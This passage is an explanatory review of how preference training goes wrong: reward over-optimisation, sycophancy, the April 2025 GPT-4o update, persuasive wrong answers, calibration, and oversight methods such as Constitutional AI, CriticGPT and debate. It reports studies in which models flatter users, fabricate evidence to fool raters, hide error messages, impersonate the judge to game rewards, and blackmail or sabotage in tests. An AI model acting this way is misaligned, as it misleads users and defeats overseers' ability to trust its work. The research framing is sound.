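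Users can recover some variety by asking for several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends requesting, for example, five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one piece at a time. The probabilities may not be needed, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without them worked about as well or better.

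### Remedies and how they fail

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but Gao and colleagues found that it did little more than stopping training early would. Quality depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings, and other teams have needed the penalty to keep training stable.

A strong penalty also limits real improvement. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the WebGPT answers shrank to 120 tokens but lost to ordinary PPO's answers 55% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained story-writing models with DPO on fresh answers, and the peak quality rating rose from 357 to 1,122 as β, which sets the strength of the penalty, fell from 0.1 to 0.002.

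The KL penalty can fail altogether if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose ordinary answers score about 0, but the reward model gives 10,000 to a nonsense answer that the starting model writes once in a million times. A policy that writes the nonsense once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 10, even though the assistant is no better. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006, because the other 999 answers are the same as before, so the penalty barely offsets the gain.

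Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. When the heavy tail comes from errors rather than quality, such a policy can reach the target without being more useful than the starting model. The trick doesn't work with bell-shaped errors. A one-in-a-million error would be less than five standard deviations above average, so writing that answer once in a thousand times would raise the average score by only about 0.005 standard deviations.

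The proof shows that bad policies with high scores and low KL exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models for heavy tails, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for text with an extreme score, using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL of about 13. Developers can rule out the worst case by capping the score.

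Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, however. The proof that a KL penalty leads to good results in the light-tailed case also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers doubt holds in practice. Length bias, for example, is not random noise.

**Groups of reward models.** Developers can train several reward models and trust a high score only when all of them give one. If three models score a padded answer 5, 1 and 0 and a plain answer 2, 2 and 2, the averages are equal, but the plain answer wins if developers use the lowest score. In experiments modelled on the 2022 study, cautious scoring of this kind reduced over-optimisation even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. But reward models trained on the same comparisons can share mistakes. If all three favour longer answers, they will all give the padded answer a high score. In the title of a 2023 paper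 cited by Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues write that such groups "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

**Fresh comparisons.** Collecting new comparisons of the policy's current answers lets developers correct the reward model where it has started to fail. If they split training into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues estimate that quality rises by

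b × d × ln k.

In the earlier example, at the peak distance of 7.4, four stages would add about 2.0 to a quality of 1.48. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra stage adds less. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage, and it covers only the errors that grow as the policy moves away. Luck still inflates the scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later experiments in which over-optimisation also slowed and the gains shrank with each round of retraining.

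**Early stopping.** Developers could solve the problem by stopping training at the peak if they knew where it was. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, with judges that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion-parameter story-writing policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while smaller ones were still near their best at about step 460. No fixed number of steps would have suited them all, and developers cannot tell from the reward model's score when to stop.

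DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the same decline in DPO and similar methods. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the decline can begin before training has gone through all the comparisons once.

### Whether larger reward models have eased the problem

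Larger models help reduce over-optimisation but haven't eliminated it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the evidence on size and cites a 6.9-billion-parameter model that over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under DPO-like training. In such methods the policy acts as its own reward model, so the result cannot separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size.

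*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports training a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of different sizes that answered without reasoning first. The average rating of a run's five best versions was 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. So it can be worth using a judge several times larger than the policy. Across all runs with judges of this kind, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with about 136 more rating points, enough to win roughly 69% of comparisons.

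The pattern was less regular for judges that reasoned first, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Larger policies also passed their peak sooner with these judges, unlike in the 2022 experiment. A developer who enlarges the policy may therefore need to enlarge the judge as well.

All these ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge in the same model family, trained on Reddit votes. It gave high ratings to one policy even though 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line. When the researchers used a different, larger model to check the gold judge's preference for policies trained by non-reasoning judges, the two agreed in only 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would give. A larger reward model may just be better at predicting the ratings of a judge that gives high ratings too easily.

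## When raters reward agreement and confidence over accuracy

Over-optimisation depends on differences between the reward model's scores and what raters prefer. But even a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly can make an assistant worse, because raters sometimes prefer the wrong answer. Suppose a user is sure that 1900 was a leap year. One answer warmly agrees and another corrects the mistake. If 60% of raters choose the first, a reward model that scores it higher is correctly predicting their preference. A larger reward model would learn this preference more precisely, and new comparisons from the same raters would show the same preference.

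### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. For example, an assistant might accept a user's false claim or praise a weak essay because the user wrote it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and criticises the field for not studying whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

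An assistant can be polite, or change its answer for a good reason, without being sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, give the example of a team lead whose colleague has missed a deadline. The team lead is frustrated, suspects that the delay was deliberate, and wants help drafting a complaint. The assistant can sympathise and still say that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. It should change that view if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to holding work back, but not just because the team lead replies, "I need you to take my side".

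The hard case is a user who says, "I've managed people for 20 years, and I know when someone is doing this on purpose." Experience can make the user's judgement more reliable, but it isn't evidence about this colleague. Pulipaka and colleagues would count it as sycophancy if the assistant accepted the accusation because of the user's seniority. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that experience should make the assistant slightly less sceptical.

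### What raters and reward models chose in 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution when users said they liked it or had written it. They also gave in to mild objections. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

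To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and tone, and a statistical model used those features to predict the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

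The researchers then tested this preference directly with 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a well-written answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the correction gave no reasons, while the agreeable answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still won 45% of the time.

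Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, showed a similar pattern. They usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't always tell which answer was true. Wanting their own views confirmed was probably not the main reason for their mistakes, since they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, at least not by design.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, though the same reward model reduced them more when its prompt asked for truthful answers. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

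### How training amplifies agreement

A modest bias among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant, as the exact solution to the RLHF training objective shows. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. If 60% of raters prefer agreement, agreeing answers score about 0.41 higher than corrections.

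| Raters who prefer agreement | Policy agrees, β = 1 | Policy agrees, β = 0.5 | Policy agrees, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
| 40% | 22% | 16% | 0.7% |

So the same training can nearly eliminate sycophancy or make it almost universal, depending on which side of 50% the raters fall.

Real answers get many different scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result, which in the notation used here is

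change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the starting model's chance of agreeing, m₁ is the average of exp(score/β) over its agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its corrections, and Z is the average over all its answers. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. When β is large, this nearly always depends on which group has the higher average score. When β is small, the highest-scoring answers dominate the averages, so a few very persuasive sycophantic answers can outweigh many good corrections. Light training could therefore reduce sycophancy while heavier training with the same reward model increased it.

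To measure how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the user's error and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common, while on the rest it made sycophancy less common. The experiment supports the predicted mechanism, but because the model was told whether to agree, the 30–40% figure does not estimate how often ordinary training increases sycophancy.

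Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy: subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would hold agreement at the starting model's rate of 30% for every value of β, but would not lower it further. Developers would need to know which of their users' claims are false and to detect agreement reliably, even when an answer only implies it. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, just as it exploits a reward model's.

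Sycophancy can also arise without preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families, from base model to release. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version, including those with only supervised fine-tuning, so skipping RLHF would not avoid the problem. When the user named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

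### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since people may favour answers that confirm what they already think. Nobody has tested this properly, but the GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's expert testers uneasy is consistent with it.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, and it completed the release on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

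OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse, but OpenAI did not publish a test that separated their effect from that of the other changes.

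The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage, and the new reward was based on the same kind of approval. If users like flattery, they will reward it in training and again in the trial.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but new versions did not have to pass a sycophancy test. Its managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

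This failure happened because OpenAI had no process that gave its testers' judgement enough weight against good metrics, not because it lacked expertise. The company had developed much of RLHF, and its testers noticed a problem before the public did. It has since promised to block releases on such judgement even when user trials look good. That is difficult because testers may also feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI did not say how often this had happened. Hiring more skilled testers would help only if the company was prepared to delay a release because of their concerns.

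### Sycophancy in current models

Simple tests for sycophancy now catch very little. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran several on GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of the 24 results were 0%. The samples were small, but such tests can no longer tell recent models apart. Subtler forms of sycophancy remain, however. In a sample of ten open-ended questions, Haiku 4.5 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for people.

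*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested 11 leading models in about 760,000 short exchanges. In one experiment, a model judged whether an action in a short moral story was wrong. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the model's verdict without offering an opinion. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model changed its verdict after each of these replies than when the user only asked it to answer again.

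| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdicts. The ranking of the other models depended so heavily on the user's wording that a single sycophancy score would be misleading. Models also changed their verdicts far more on stories they found difficult. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5 was least decided, the opposite opinion raised the rate at which it changed its verdict by 92 points.

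The moral stories have no official right answers, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake. On arithmetic problems, which do have right answers, the researchers found two quite different reactions to pressure. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish these reactions.

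Sycophancy shows little sign of falling steadily from one model generation to the next. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models on a scale of 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 for sycophancy and the much more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 1.42, while the generation in between did worse. Both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, so there was little room for improvement on these prompts.

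Sycophancy is harder to avoid in longer conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues had an AI model play a user who presses a point over five messages, responding to the assistant's replies. They found that eight widely used models either gave way or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. The researchers favoured scenarios that another model had failed, so the test shows what can go wrong more than how often it does. They also say that no training method is yet an established fix, since both DPO and supervised fine-tuning can produce sycophancy even with carefully filtered data.

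### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters with little time can also approve a wrong answer because it is convincing, even when it has nothing to do with the user's opinions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes such answers more convincing. The study used two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

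The researchers then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after RLHF, with bonuses for correct judgements. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

| | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Increase |
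|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The models barely improved at either task. The reading model had made up evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was irrelevant nonsense, and its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its made-up statistics looked authoritative. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so people relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. People spent slightly longer judging the programs after RLHF, so carelessness does not explain the result.

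The training was much less realistic than the paper suggests. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so the policy could only learn to sound right. On questions with two options, its accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after.

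Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two reading experiments with the whole passage, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the passages short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy still did not fall as its reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the part with human judges. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.

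Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as realistic because people with limited time cannot check a long document either. This is partly fair, since a rater who skims a legal contract may judge answers about it little better than a reward model that never saw it. But a developer would normally let the assistant read the whole document, and it could then earn reward by answering correctly. The human results are still good evidence that training against a judge who cannot check the facts can produce answers that fool people, but they are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this.

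### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 90 of them should be correct. If only 70 are, it is overconfident. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a model that is right only 60% of the time is still perfectly calibrated if its confidence is 60%.

Preference training can harm calibration. Raters who cannot check an answer may take a confident tone as a sign that it is right, and a reward model can learn the same bias from their ratings. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model tested favoured answers that came with a high confidence score, and that models stated higher confidence after RLHF than before.

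The other way involves the probabilities a model gives to its answers, and it can happen even if raters don't prefer confident answers. Suppose a base model faces many questions with two possible answers, giving one a probability of 60% and the other 40%, and each is right that often. The reward model scores the likelier answer 1 point higher. With β at 0.5, the trained policy gives that answer 92% of the time, although it is still right only 60% of the time. Overall accuracy rises from 52% to 58%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would see progress while calibration got worse. Something like this may have happened to GPT-4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

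Confident errors begin before RLHF. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training removes some errors, including common misconceptions.

The researchers argue that other errors persist because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points more than admitting ignorance. Nine of ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

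Replacing raters with automatic checks does not solve this, because a right-or-wrong reward creates the same incentive. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO answers a question 16 times, and it says "I don't know" 15 times and guesses correctly once by luck. The guess gets an advantage of 3.9 and each honest answer gets −0.26, so training makes guessing more likely. If the guess had been wrong, it would have received the same reward as the honest answers, and training would not have discouraged it.

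Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, since answering would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. A model that is 90% sure should answer, for an average of 0.6 points. Kalai and colleagues want to add these penalties to the tests developers already compete on, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence while dozens of others reward guessing.

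In September 2025, the researchers reported that the latest models still made confident errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 4 each invented a title for his dissertation. These examples are too few and too old to estimate the error rate of late-2026 models. Newer models can recall more facts, and those with web search can look up a dissertation title, but neither improvement trains a model to respond "I don't know" when it fails to find the answer.

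## Judging answers that raters cannot check

More time, or a chance to look things up, would help many raters who approve wrong answers. But some work is too hard for any rater a developer could hire, which leads to a more basic argument:

1. RLHF rewards the answers that raters approve of.
2. On some tasks, no available rater can tell good work from bad.
3. So on those tasks, RLHF does not reliably reward good work.

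If raters can only guess, their choices roughly cancel out and training changes little. Training becomes dangerous when bad work looks better than good work, because the model then learns to produce more bad work.

The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object fits this argument. The raters knew what a grasp was but couldn't judge depth until OpenAI added lines to the picture. Without those lines, better raters would probably have made the same mistake, so the second premise depends on what raters can see as well as what they know.

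A long proof can be hard to judge even though everything the rater needs is on the page. If one step out of 200 is false, a rater who has time to check only 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. A mathematician would check each step better but might need hours for some. If somebody writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check every step.

A large code change combines both difficulties. The rater may have to read thousands of lines, and their effect depends on other parts of the system and on inputs nobody has tried. The rater can run tests, but a change that passes them all may still have a security hole.

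### Raters who see only part of the work

When an assistant browses the web or runs commands, its user usually sees the result and little of the work behind it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what RLHF rewards in this situation. In their model, raters see a log of what happened, form beliefs about the rest, and prefer whichever log suggests the better outcome. For any policy, on average,

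apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the policy with the highest apparent value. If that policy is truly worse than the best one, raters must overestimate it more than the best policy or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. They prove that at least one of these must occur, provided that the same events always produce the same log.

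One of the paper's examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 5, skipping the installation is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not the assistant hides errors. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation.

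| Policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install and show errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.6 | 2.76 |

Training would teach the assistant to hide errors. With these values, hiding errors would stop increasing its reward only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. But too much suspicion causes overjustification: if raters assume that a silent log means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce long logs that raters don't want to read.

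Developers could try to make the reward model account for what raters can and cannot see. In four tests on tiny simulated tasks, standard RLHF never learned the best policy, while the adjusted version learned it in three, once apparently by luck. The adjustment can fail even when developers know exactly what raters believe. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so developers can't tell from raters' choices which setting they would prefer. These results also apply to DPO.

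### Whether judging is easier than doing

The main objection to the second premise is that people can often judge work they could not do themselves. For example, it is easy to check that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding them took a computer weeks. Christiano and colleagues designed their method partly for tasks that people can judge but would struggle to do, such as controlling robots with many joints and very non-human bodies.

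The objection holds when success is visible in the result or quick to check. It fails when good work must have no serious fault anywhere, as with secure software, or when the result comes years later, as with pension advice. It also fails when the judge has to redo the work. A judge who finds a mistake in a maths solution may still have to solve the problem, because the final answer could be right despite the mistake.

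Even short programs can be hard to judge. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, asked contractors from ChatGPT's rater pool to review code containing deliberate bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer bugs than language models did. They wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

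Judging also gets harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work that found larger models' answers harder to criticise, but larger models better critics. Most proposals for scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise work they could not judge reliably unaided, try to use models' skill as critics to offset the difficulty of judging their answers.

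### AI feedback and Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's researchers used AI feedback to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The "constitution" was a list of 16 principles.

In the first stage, the researchers asked an assistant trained only to be helpful for help with, for example, hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommended an app. They then asked it what was harmful about its answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, but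 the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

The second stage is RLHF in which a model does some of the rating. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model received both answers and a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and gave a probability that each answer was better. The researchers trained the reward model on these 183,000 comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness.

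Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than an older one trained on human harm labels. It also explained its refusals, whereas the older assistant often just said it couldn't answer. But the test was biased towards the new assistant, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer explained refusals, while the raters who supplied the older labels had been told to consider only harm.

The method still needed a good deal of human judgement. People supplied all the helpfulness comparisons, about 42,000 of the harmful prompts, and worked examples for the models to follow. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in what they call an ad hoc way. When too much training made the assistant preachy and it began telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", people had to notice the problem and rewrite the principles.

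AI feedback based on written principles is fairly well suited to judging harm because harm is often visible in the answer. But a feedback model that can't find the false step in a long proof won't find it just because it has been instructed to prefer correct proofs. AI feedback makes judgement cheaper and more consistent, but it extends what developers can judge only where the model judges better than the available raters.

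### How developers use published principles in 2026

Anthropic now uses its constitution throughout post-training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. First, a base model trains on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that follow it, all written by models. Supervised fine-tuning then uses answers that Claude has revised to fit the constitution. The last step is reinforcement learning in varied situations.

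In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas, then tested it in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone or sabotage research. The model misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the final revision of the training answers.

The researchers tried using scores from Anthropic's RLHF reward model to choose examples of an AI resisting such temptations. This worked worse than having a language model remove the examples in which the AI gave in, probably because the reward model's scores were unreliable in these situations.

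OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation, written mainly for people to read and usually up to three months ahead of how the models behave. OpenAI tests its models against the Spec with a set of example scenarios. The Spec does not cover training methods. The company argues that a capable model can work out the right answer in maths, but that intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. It calls putting the Spec into practice "both an art and an active area of research".

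In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), current models do not yet fully follow the new version, and OpenAI is looking for training methods to help them do so.

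### Critiques that help the rater

Another approach keeps the human rater but adds a model that points out possible errors. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to do this. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT with ordinary RLHF.

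The best figures on how much critiques help raters come from ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor marks to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the difference comes partly from which answers were reviewed. About three-quarters of CriticGPT's reports did not lead to a much lower rating. CriticGPT had learned to criticise only code, and most of these answers did not involve code.

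On code, CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone. They made fewer false claims than it did, but more than contractors who worked without it.

False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 code changes contain a serious bug, and a critic flags 4 of those along with 19 of the 95 sound ones. Then 19 of its 23 warnings are false, and the rater still has to work out which ones, though a specific warning is quicker to check than a whole program.

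The programs were short, and the researchers did not test changes spread over several files. They also did not train an assistant on the improved ratings to see whether it wrote better code.

### Debate

In debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which answer is right. If one step in a 200-step proof is false, the opposing model has a reason to point it out, and the judge may need to check only that step. This works if a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that formal versions of debate need only a few human judgements to catch a false claim, but that people can get those judgements wrong.

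The largest recent test with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 participants. Each chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, then chose again after reading arguments from Claude Opus 4.5. Some participants read a debate between two copies of the model, while others questioned a single copy that had to argue for the false statement half the time.

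| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but a single adviser did not. Carro and colleagues treat the adviser as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, in which the rater hears only one side. Still, 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a reward based on one person's verdict would often be wrong. Results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

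Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. In their experiment, one model solved a coding or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Criticism improved the judgements for three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check that both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

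Those experiments did not change the models' weights. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate still works when models train to win it. One Gemini model learned both to solve hard maths problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker Gemini model judged each solution by voting on it eight times. If six votes were in favour, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

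Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and the judge's checking had become superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the two-point higher peak, because developers without answer keys can't tell when to stop training.

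The critic learned bad habits too. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. It then found real gaps in solutions but also raised petty objections, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was right. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it often made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error in a proof.

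Nobody yet knows whether the benefit carries over to questions without a clear right answer. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank the main oversight methods for AI agents in real use.

### What automatic checks cover

Verifiable rewards avoid the problem of persuasion, because a program that compares two numbers isn't affected by how confident the solution sounds. Besides maths answers and program tests, they can cover simple instructions, such as a word limit, and logic puzzles with one correct solution.

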